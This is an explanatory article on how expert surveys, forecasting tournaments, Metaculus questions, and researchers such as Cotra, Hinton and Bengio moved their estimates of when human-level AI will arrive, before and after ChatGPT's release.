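# How estimates of when human-level AI will arrive shortened after ChatGPT

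## What the forecasts measure and where they stood before ChatGPT

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. People have tried to predict its arrival for decades. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 surveys on the question, the oldest from 1972. Between 2020 and 2026, most of the published dates moved closer. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is the obvious candidate for a cause, since it gave the general public access to a capable language model (software that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a passage). OpenAI had released GPT-3, an earlier model of the same family, in 2020, and it released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023.

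### Dates as probabilities

Most of the dates in this debate are 50% dates, meaning the year by which a person or group gives the milestone an even chance of being reached. The range of years they consider plausible can be very wide. In 2022, AI researchers had a joint 50% date of 2060 but also gave a 10% chance by 2029, so an arrival in 2035 would not have shown them to be wrong.

The largest series of such surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes how the survey turns answers into a date. Half of the respondents estimate how likely the milestone is to be reached within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The researchers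 fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers and then average the curves year by year. The 50% date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

Zhang and colleagues combined the curves differently, by taking the median of the two parameters that fix each curve's shape. Applied to the 2016 survey, this method gives a 50% date of 2058, while the averaging method gives 2061. Since the same answers can produce dates three years apart, small movements in the forecasts shouldn't be given much weight. Both methods also assume that the milestone will eventually arrive, which some respondents may doubt. The form of the question seems to matter more than the method of combining answers. In their own survey, Zhang and colleagues found that people asked to name years gave waiting times 57% shorter than people asked to name probabilities, although they warn that this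 result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they ran.

### One name, several milestones

"Human-level AI" can mean quite different things, and a date is of little use without the milestone it belongs to.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | ESPAI |
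| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | For every occupation, machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people | ESPAI |
| Transformative AI | Software changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did | Forecasts by the analyst Ajeya Cotra |
| AGI, in public statements | AI is about as capable as people at most intellectual work, with no agreed test | Interviews and essays by the heads of AI companies |

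Survey respondents expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much sooner than full automation of labor (FAOL), although the two are defined almost identically. HLMI concerns tasks and FAOL concerns occupations, but an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Both concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them, and both exclude work where being human is the point, such as sitting on a jury. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and four colleagues, reported a 2016 survey that put both questions to researchers. The 50% date was 45 years away for HLMI and 122 years away for FAOL.

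Grace and colleagues also found a gap of more than sixty years in each later round, and they do not know what causes it. Respondents reach the FAOL question only after thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may make the task look harder. Only the HLMI question tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some may also read "occupation" as including physical work, or as requiring that employers actually replace people. If the two phrases describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by the wording rather than the content. Either way, comparing an HLMI date from one year with a FAOL date from another cannot show that anyone changed their mind.

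People use the term AGI even more loosely in public statements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Before Redwood Research could assess that prediction in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, it had to write a more precise version that events could prove true or false. Such dates may well be sincere and well informed, but they aren't directly comparable to a survey date for machines that beat people at every task.

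Transformative AI, unlike the other milestones, is defined by its effect on the world rather than by a level of skill. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra's working definition was AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles in two and a half years instead of 25. This is easier to reach than HLMI in one respect, because machines that only complement human workers could in principle cause such growth. It is harder in another, because growth might stay at an ordinary rate for a while even after very capable machines exist.

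### Two ways to measure a shift

The researchers' 50% date for HLMI was 2060 in AI Impacts' 2022 survey and 2047 in its 2023 survey, 13 years earlier. The number of years remaining, which is the 50% date minus the year of the forecast, fell from 38 to 24. That drop of about 14 years includes the year that passed between the surveys.

Whether forecasts are compared by calendar date or by years remaining hardly matters over a single year, but over longer periods it can change how much the timeline appears to have shortened. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported that the forecast date had moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 (later data cleaning made it 2060). The date had moved only two years in six, but the years remaining had fallen from 45 to 37, so Grace could also correctly describe the timeline as about eight years shorter.

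The calendar shift is the better guide to whether people changed their minds, but a forecaster who learns only that the milestone has not yet arrived should still move the date slightly later, because the probability once assigned to past years now belongs to later ones. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 60% by 2060. If 2030 passes without it and there is no other news, their 50% date should become roughly 2055. Keeping it at 2050 would mean that something had given them reason to expect it sooner. There is also an old suspicion that AI forecasters always place the goal the same number of years away, in which case the 2016 estimate of 2061 would have become 2067 by 2022. The date barely moved, so timelines may have shortened somewhat even in those six years.

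### Opinion before November 2022

Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018, mostly in September and October 2019, before GPT-3. The 296 researchers who gave forecasts put the combined chance of human-level AI at 50% by 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 respondents when their answers were combined the same way. The difference was not statistically significant. The 2019 target was also easier to meet, since it required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while the 2016 target required every task. Similar dates for an easier target suggest, if anything, that opinion had become slightly more cautious.

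A smaller part of the study also found a shift to later dates. The team gave the original HLMI wording again to people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers it could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could be chance, but it is a rare case of the same individuals answering the same question twice. The forecasts that followed moved in the opposite direction, to earlier dates.

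The 2019 respondents did not expect human-level AI any sooner than those of 2016 had, but they gave earlier dates for 13 of 18 specific tasks. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, a change that Zhang and colleagues tentatively link to then-recent advances in language models.

The last large set of forecasts before ChatGPT came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters (people chosen for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts argued in teams, revised their forecasts and had incentives to be accurate. Forecasts closed on 31 October, thirty days before ChatGPT came out. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the results. To avoid defining AGI, one question had participants forecast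 whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that it exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The experts as a whole gave 3%, 45.5% and 85%. Specialists in AI gave 9% by 2030, but only five of them answered.

The same tournament shows how much a forecast can depend on the definition used. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 on another question, about a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. They gave 3.8% to transformative AI,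 defined as a year in which world output grows by more than 15%. ChatGPT appeared during that survey, yet the answers were still far more conservative than those from the tournament. Hadshar calls the forecasters' views apparently inconsistent, which seems fair. The follow-up also offered no reward for accuracy and no discussion, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

Some of these forecasts now look too cautious. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and the AI specialists 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the tournament, *What did forecasters get right and wrong...*. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. These misses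 don't prove that their dates for AGI were also wrong, but part of any later shortening could come from forecasters correcting for benchmark progress that was faster than they had expected.

### Cotra's revision in the summer of 2022

Some forecasters had already begun to correct their estimates. The best-documented case is Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) modelled when transformative AI would become affordable. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the model compares the computation needed to train such a system with the computation developers would be able to buy in a given year. She estimated the computation needed from biological reference points such as the human brain. Her best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's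 AI timelines* lists 2090 as her conservative date for a 50% chance and 2040 as her aggressive one.

On 3 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reported Ajeya Cotra's updated forecast for transformative AI. She now gave a 15% chance of it arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved ten years earlier, to the aggressive end of her previous range, and the wait it implied had fallen from 30 years to 18.

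Her top-ranked reason was that she had lowered the bar for what an AI system would need to do. In 2020 she had pictured a system able to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She had since come to think that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would speed up the rest. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI systems made the field ten times faster, the job would take about one year. Such a system might also need less training, since it would not have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. She therefore gave more weight to the possibility that scaling up language models alone would be enough.

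Other reasons concerned the world rather than the target being forecast. Deep learning had kept improving with scale for two more years, though it could have stalled. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. She expected profitable AI products to draw more money into research, which her first model had left out, and she had found that her 2020 figure for computation per dollar was too low by a factor of nearly ten. She judged the few considerations that pointed towards later dates to be much weaker. She also admitted that she might be biased in both directions, by reluctance to move too far from a published estimate and by a social circle in which short timelines were the norm.

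Part of the ten-year shift reflects a change in what she was forecasting, and part reflects her correction of an old input. Neither depended on a new product. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that her original model forecast spending and hardware prices fairly accurately but underestimated algorithmic progress (getting the same result from less computation). It puts that progress at 200% a year, where she had assumed 30%. Anyone tracking algorithmic progress would have had reason to shorten their timeline even without ChatGPT.

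One team in the 2022 tournament cited her update in its written rationale and added that the AGI forecasts on Metaculus, a public website that combines its users' predictions, had all moved nearer as GPT-3 and the new image generators appeared. Forecasts made after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 that give earlier dates may therefore continue a trend that had already begun, and timing alone can't establish that ChatGPT caused the change. This argument is weaker for the researchers surveyed in ESPAI, whose predicted calendar date had barely changed by the summer of 2022.

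Cotra's update also suggests one way ChatGPT itself could have affected forecasts. She was surprised that language models had not found more commercial use, in products such as assistants that write emails. ChatGPT's mass audience was new evidence for anyone who shared her doubts about the models' commercial usefulness.

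## The drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) from 12 June to 3 August 2022, about four months before ChatGPT's release, and again from 5 to 24 October 2023, ten months after it. In the second survey, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving was 13 years earlier than in the first.

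### Who answered

In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It got 738 responses, a rate of 17%. In 2023, it wrote to every author it could reach from those two conferences and four more venues (the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*). It got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The questions were nearly identical in both years.

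AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes an initial trial in which AI Impacts offered about a thousand researchers $50 to take part and offered another thousand nothing. The paid group responded more often, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described its topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI's dangers.

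The comparison is between two groups of respondents, rather than between earlier and later answers from the same individuals, though some researchers may have answered both surveys. Each date is also based on fewer people than the total number of respondents, because AI Impacts gave each person a random selection of the questions. The HLMI date is based on answers from 461 people in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023, and the FAOL date on answers from 202 and 774.

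### From three answers to one date

In the 2023 survey, respondents who gave years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) put a 10% chance on it arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, going by the median answers. Grace and colleagues get their headline date by fitting a gamma curve to each respondent's answers and averaging the curves.

The date when the averaged curve reaches 50% can differ from a typical respondent's 50% date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three researchers answer in 2023 and give 50% dates of 2033, 2043 and 2123, so the median is 2043. By 2043, their curves might have reached 81%, 50% and 8%, which average to 46%. The average would reach 50% in about 2046. If the third researcher had said 2053 instead, their curve would be at about 34% in 2043. The average would then be 55% in that year, and would have reached 50% in about 2041. The median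 is 2043 in both cases, but the averaged date is five years earlier in the second because one researcher gave an earlier date. The survey's headline date can therefore fall even if the median researcher's answer stays the same.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) used the 2023 answers to check how much these choices matter. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. He found very poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when he substituted curves that match every point exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

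Other choices also change the combined forecast a great deal. Taking the median of the curves in each year instead of the mean gives lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones in the later years. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is an improvement. He also argues that HLMI and FAOL are two wordings of one question, and pools them with equal weight. With both changes, the combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original method applied to HLMI alone gives 2031, 2047 and 2110 for the same probabilities.

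The same survey can yield a 50% date of 2047 or 2073, and most readers will only have seen the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL; six of them gave only HLMI and one gave both. Instead of a single date, he would rather report that researchers think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103. He reanalysed only the 2023 survey, so his work bears on the date it gives but can't settle how far that date had moved since the 2022 survey.

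### How far the dates moved

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

(These are the figures in the appendix of Grace and colleagues, whose main text has 2136 for FAOL in 2016.)

AI Impacts summed up the change as a drop of one to five decades. The forecast moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for FAOL, but the time remaining shrank by a little over a third in each case, from 38 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL.

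The 10% dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but for both milestones they were still slightly later than in 2016. FAOL's 50% date had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, for no obvious reason, so about half of its drop in 2023 only reversed that increase.

Grace and colleagues checked whether the drop could be chance by applying Yuen's test, which compares averages after setting aside the most extreme answers, to the half of respondents who had named years. The expected wait had fallen by 12.5 years for HLMI (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) and by 37.5 years for FAOL (13 to 62). About a year of each drop is the time that passed between the surveys. Even allowing for that, sampling noise is a poor explanation for either drop, though the size of the FAOL drop is very uncertain.

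The forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 of them in both years, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and the 50% date moved only 1.0 year closer on average. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. The short waits forecast for most tasks partly explain the contrast, since the researchers in 2023 expected all but six of their 39 tasks within ten years, and a date only a few years away can't move 13 years closer.

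Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' forecasts moved later for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare, but their forecast for when machines could do every task moved earlier. Respondents also expected the automation of truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants later than their predecessors had in 2016, but they expected the automation of AI researchers sooner. The expected wait for that job fell by about 22 years between 2022 and 2023. This may help to explain the earlier date for every task, since someone who believes that machines will soon do AI research has a reason to expect the rest to follow quickly, even if they have become more cautious about particular tasks.

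### Different people or different questions

The change in who received the survey explains little of the drop. Four of the six venues were new in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the new venues and from the two original conferences gave similar 50% dates. The dates differed by about a quarter of a year for HLMI and by 6.3 years for FAOL, whose 50% date moved 48 years earlier between the surveys.

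Different sorts of people may also have chosen to respond to the two surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. That would make the forecast dates earlier in both years. It could cause a drop between the surveys only if the imbalance had grown, which is conceivable after a year in which AI was constantly in the news.

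The available checks don't suggest that the 2023 sample was skewed toward people who expect HLMI early. Only 7.6% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject were a small minority. Grace and colleagues also compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People from Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents who had taken their first degree there expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than the rest. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date, if anything. The team made this comparison only for 2023, so the mix of respondents may still have changed somewhat since 2022.

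Data cleaning does not explain the drop. In 2022 the team replaced the answer "never" with the latest year that anyone else had given, and in 2023 they replaced it with 100 million years. If that change had any effect, it would have made the 2023 date later.

The wording of the question has a far larger effect than any of this. In 2023, respondents who were asked to name years for given probabilities had a combined 50% date for HLMI 17 years away. For those asked to name probabilities for given years, it was 34 years away. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median person in the first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away, while the median person in the second gave a 30% chance within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40.

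This inconsistency doesn't explain the drop. AI Impacts split its respondents evenly between the two wordings in both years, and even the longer wait in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years that Grace and colleagues give for both wordings combined in 2022.

### What a gap of 70 years says about the dates

In 2023 the dates for HLMI and FAOL were 69 years apart, a larger gap than the drop on either question, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, lists the experts' inconsistent and unreliable predictions first among the survey's main weaknesses and says the forecasts should serve as rough estimates.

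The 50% date for FAOL is also hard to interpret because opinion is split. Adamczewski found that when researchers were asked about 2080 or 2100, one large group gave FAOL a chance close to zero and another gave it a chance close to 100%. The 50% date falls between the two groups, so it matches few researchers' views. It can also shift by decades when a modest number of people change sides, which may be why it has changed so much from survey to survey.

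The change between the surveys is more reliable than the dates themselves. Question wording can shift the answer from 2047 to 2116, but it presumably had a similar effect in 2022, so most of that effect cancels out when the surveys are compared. The answers to both questions moved earlier by about the same proportion. It seems safe to conclude that researchers in late 2023 expected human-level AI considerably sooner than researchers in mid-2022 had. The 13-year figure is much less certain, and 2047 can't be taken as the profession's considered estimate.

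### Whether ChatGPT was the reason

AI Impacts did not ask anyone why their forecast had changed, and it couldn't have asked most respondents, because they had not given a forecast before. In the fourteen months between the surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, the Center for AI Safety published a statement on AI risk, and governments began to work on regulation. Researchers may have responded to the technology, to the alarm about it, or to each other.

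The pattern across tasks offers some indirect evidence that language models had impressed the respondents. Grace and colleagues ran their significance test on each of the 32 tasks. Seven show a significantly shorter wait at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce one or two. Five of the seven involve language: transcribing speech, translating speech with the help of subtitles, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions that have no settled answer, and writing a bestseller. The forecasts for folding laundry, assembling Lego and playing Angry Birds barely changed. The pattern can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of GPT-4 or the less famous models of the same period.

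However, when AI Impacts asked researchers whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time there, 60% chose the second half in 2023, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016. The rise from 2022 would probably have been larger if researchers had seen their own specialities transformed. Many of them may have changed their view of AI as a whole because of results in a part of the field they didn't work in, which would put them in much the same position as other informed observers.

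### How the task forecasts turned out

It is too early to score the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but AI has already achieved many of the individual tasks in the surveys. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 forecasts, with help from judges where the call was subjective.

| Task | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2022 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
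| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting algorithm | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 respondents did well. Of the 12 forecasts whose errors Alexander could classify, six were too early and six too late. The 2022 respondents were too late on all nine tasks that had been achieved by the time he wrote, and eight of those were achieved outside the respondents' 90% range. Several of the nine, including the Python code and the poker, had been achieved before the survey began, but AI Impacts had kept them in so that the questions would match those of 2016.

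Respondents did no better on tasks that were still open, which suggests that they hadn't simply taken the other questions for a trick. The judges decided that ChatGPT had achieved five of the open tasks within months of the survey, while respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. The error is even larger under the survey's definition, which counts a task as feasible once a leading lab could do it within a year if it chose to.

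Alexander's explanation is that people without a worked-out model of AI progress guess a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, and give the same number whenever they are asked. The surveys partly support this, since the median date forecast for tasks moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. It would have moved six years if respondents had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

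The 2022 forecasts had lagged behind events, so part of the 2023 drop was an overdue correction. That correction was small for the tasks, where forecasts moved by an average of one year. But if researchers usually predict that human-level AI is the same number of years away whenever they are surveyed, it is more notable that this number fell by a third in fourteen months.

### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran a fourth wave of the survey in December 2024. In October 2025 it still described the results as coming soon, but by October 2026 it had published them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the expected dates had moved closer again.

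One of the new forecasts already looks far too late. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years early, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

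Researchers had underestimated AI's progress in mathematics before. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait for many language tasks shortened, but the wait for AI that can prove publishable theorems did not change. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove such theorems. Researchers seem to have shortened their forecasts mainly for abilities that chatbots had already shown. Even after two years of experience with ChatGPT and its successors, they did not expect the progress in mathematics that followed over the next two years.

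## How Metaculus forecasters, Hinton and Bengio moved their dates

The two ESPAI surveys were fourteen months apart, so they can't show when opinion changed between them. Metaculus users can change their forecasts on any day, so the site's dates can be compared with the timing of particular events. Two of its questions are about AGI, and they are easy to confuse.

### Weak and strict AGI

A Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), opened the weak question on 18 January 2020. It asks when someone will publicly announce a single AI system that can do four things. A commenter under Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) quotes the criteria in full:

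- pass a Turing test (a text conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

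The strict question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened on 23 August 2020. Like the superforecasters' question in the 2022 tournament, it requires an AI system to pass a Turing test, show broad knowledge and solve programming problems, but it also requires general robotic abilities.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, objects that the strict definition is too hard to meet in one respect and too easy in another. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system might do most office work years before it qualified. But a system could also qualify without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas.

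### The forecasts before ChatGPT

The weak forecast was 2050 in early 2020, when only about 20 people had answered, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It was about 2032 that November and 2047 by October 2021. In April 2022, after a series of new research papers, it dropped six years to 2036.

The figures of 2032, 2047 and 2036 almost certainly come from the weak question, not the strict one. Their question had 354 forecasters in April 2022, while Epoch AI counted 314 on the strict question six months later. The April drop also started from about 2042, and according to The Decoder, the weak forecast stood at that date about a year before it reached January 2026.

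The strict forecast followed a similar path. Commenters on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* plotted its history and found that the predicted date had moved later throughout 2021, then started moving rapidly earlier around the start of 2022. They disagreed about the month when it turned, but it was well before ChatGPT. One commenter extended the trend to find when the predicted date would match the current date. A line through the whole history put AGI on 9 October 2025, and a line through the forecasts from 2022 onward put it on 31 October 2023. Both dates have passed and Metaculus hasn't resolved the question, so the speed at which a predicted date moves earlier seems a poor guide to when the event will happen.

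### From 2040 to 2030

From October 2022 onward, it is clear which question each reading belongs to. The table gives the 50% dates, including one from a page that Longterm Wiki saved.

| Date of reading | Strict question | Weak question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October 2022 | 2039 | – | Epoch AI |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 2028 | Hadshar |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2033 | about mid-2025 | Leong |
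| December 2024 | 2031 | – | 80,000 Hours |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | – | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2027 | Metaculus |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | September 2027 | Metaculus |
| After 10 November 2026 | April 2030 | – | Metaculus |

Seven weeks before ChatGPT's release, the strict forecast was 2039. On 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the forecast date was about ten years away. The 2039 figure is also cited for early 2023, an easy mistake because Epoch AI's review lists it beside forecasts from 2023.

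The strict date therefore moved about seven years earlier in under five months. Little of that shift seems to have been an immediate response to ChatGPT. The weak forecast went from 2028 at the end of October to 30 October 2027 on 9 December, nine days after the release, and then to about mid-2025 by late March. Forecasters seem to have reacted more to GPT-4, or to what they learned about the models over the winter, than to the launch.

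Since then, the strict forecast has moved three years later during 2025 and three years earlier during 2026. Its latest date, 15 April 2030, is eleven days from its early 2025 date. The time left until the forecast date has fallen from about ten years in March 2023 to about three and a half, but more than half of that drop is due to time passing. In mid-2026, the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

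In March 2023, Metaculus forecasters expected AI to meet the weak question's conditions in about two years, and in October 2025 they still expected it to take about two years. AI had achieved gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad by then, so school mathematics was hardly the obstacle. The narrower conditions, such as the Atari game or the limit on SAT exams in the training data, probably explain more of the delay, because developers have little reason to build a system that meets them all.

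### Did the forecast fall from 50 years to five?

80,000 Hours writes that the Metaculus forecast fell from 50 years away in 2020 to five years away, and calls the figure a mean in one place and a median in another. The two can differ widely when a forecast is lopsided. In October 2022 the strict question had a median of 2039, but according to Epoch AI's figures a tenth of the probability lay beyond 2193, which would make the mean much later than the median.

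The claim's endpoint of five years is correct for the strict question in early 2025. Its starting point of 50 years is harder to trace, but it may come from ARK Investment Management's chart *AI Is Accelerating Faster Than Forecasters Anticipated* (2024), which uses Metaculus data. Before GPT-3, the chart's average forecast is 80 years. It then falls to 50, 34, 18 and finally 8 years in January 2024. But OpenAI announced GPT-3 about three months before the strict question opened, so ARK must have taken at least the first number from somewhere else. On the weak question, forecasters put AGI 30 years away in early 2020, 12 years away that November and 26 years away in October 2021.

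Even if 50 years is a fair starting point, ChatGPT can't account for most of the fall. The strict forecast had already dropped to 18 years by the end of October 2022, so 32 years of the 45-year fall came before ChatGPT was released.

### Newcomers or changed minds

A median can fall when new forecasters join, even if no one changes their mind. During the drop of April 2022, the number of people forecasting on the question rose from 284 to 354 in a month. If the newcomers expected AGI sooner than the regulars did, they could have caused much of the drop. Commenters raised this possibility at the time and couldn't rule it out.

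The objection is stronger for the period after ChatGPT. The strict question had 314 forecasters in October 2022 and 1,499 in early 2025, so about four in five had joined in between, during a boom in public interest in AI. But the total kept growing in 2025, to about 1,800, while the date moved later, so new forecasters don't always make the date earlier. Probably some existing forecasters changed their minds and newcomers also shifted the median, but the published medians can't show how much each contributed.

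There is also little evidence that the Metaculus community forecasts AI well. In the discussion under Leong's post, Vasco Grilo listed Metaculus's Brier scores, the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On AI questions, the community scored 0.240 six months before the answer was known and 0.254 a year before, about the same as always answering 50%. The site's own weighted forecast did much better, at 0.119 and 0.107. These figures rest on 21 and 13 questions, so they are weak grounds for either trusting or dismissing a date in the 2030s.

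### Hinton's change of view

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both said in 2023 that they had revised their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive. Because each was revising his own estimate, a change in who was forecasting can't explain the difference. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning.

Hinton's earlier estimate is usually reported as 30 to 50 years, though accounts vary. In spring 2023 he left Google and told an interviewer that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He thought they were already very close to doing so. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, explains his reasons.

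Hinton estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT had between half a trillion and one trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in the human brain. Yet he said GPT-4 held "hundreds of times more" knowledge than any one person, and he concluded that its learning algorithm might be better than the brain's. He also argued that a trained model could learn new things quickly, as a physicist absorbs a new result faster than a schoolchild, although researchers had long thought neural networks learned slowly. Copies of a model can also share what they have learned almost instantly, which people can't do.

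The last point is the strongest. The comparison of connections is more doubtful, because GPT-4 knows so much partly because it was trained on so much text. Bengio estimated that ChatGPT had read as much as a person could in tens of thousands of lifetimes, so a model may know more than a person while learning much less from each page. The whole argument is also more about how capable digital minds could become than about when they will arrive.

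TIME's 2023 profile *Yoshua Bengio* reports that Hinton and Bengio separately expected AI to outperform humans at all tasks within 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. In April 2025, Hinton said that AI had developed faster than he expected and that AGI could arrive in ten years or less, according to Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. This suggests that he had moved the far end of his range from 2043 to about 2035, although saying that AGI *could* arrive by a date doesn't rule out a later one.

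### Bengio's reasoning

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that before ChatGPT he thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away". By the summer of 2023, he thought it was 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence.

He first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found that it gave incoherent answers in unusual cases. He took this as a sign that it was still far from "system 2" ability, the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. Within a month or two he was more impressed. The best systems had largely mastered language, which he hadn't expected, and in most cases they could at least appear to reason.

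GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, although OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computation, longer training and more or better data. This was awkward for Bengio, who had argued in his papers that system 2 abilities needed ingredients the models lacked. He had also worked for more than two years on a new training method that might supply them. If scale was closing part of the gap and his research might close the rest, he could no longer defend the view that human-level AI was many decades away.

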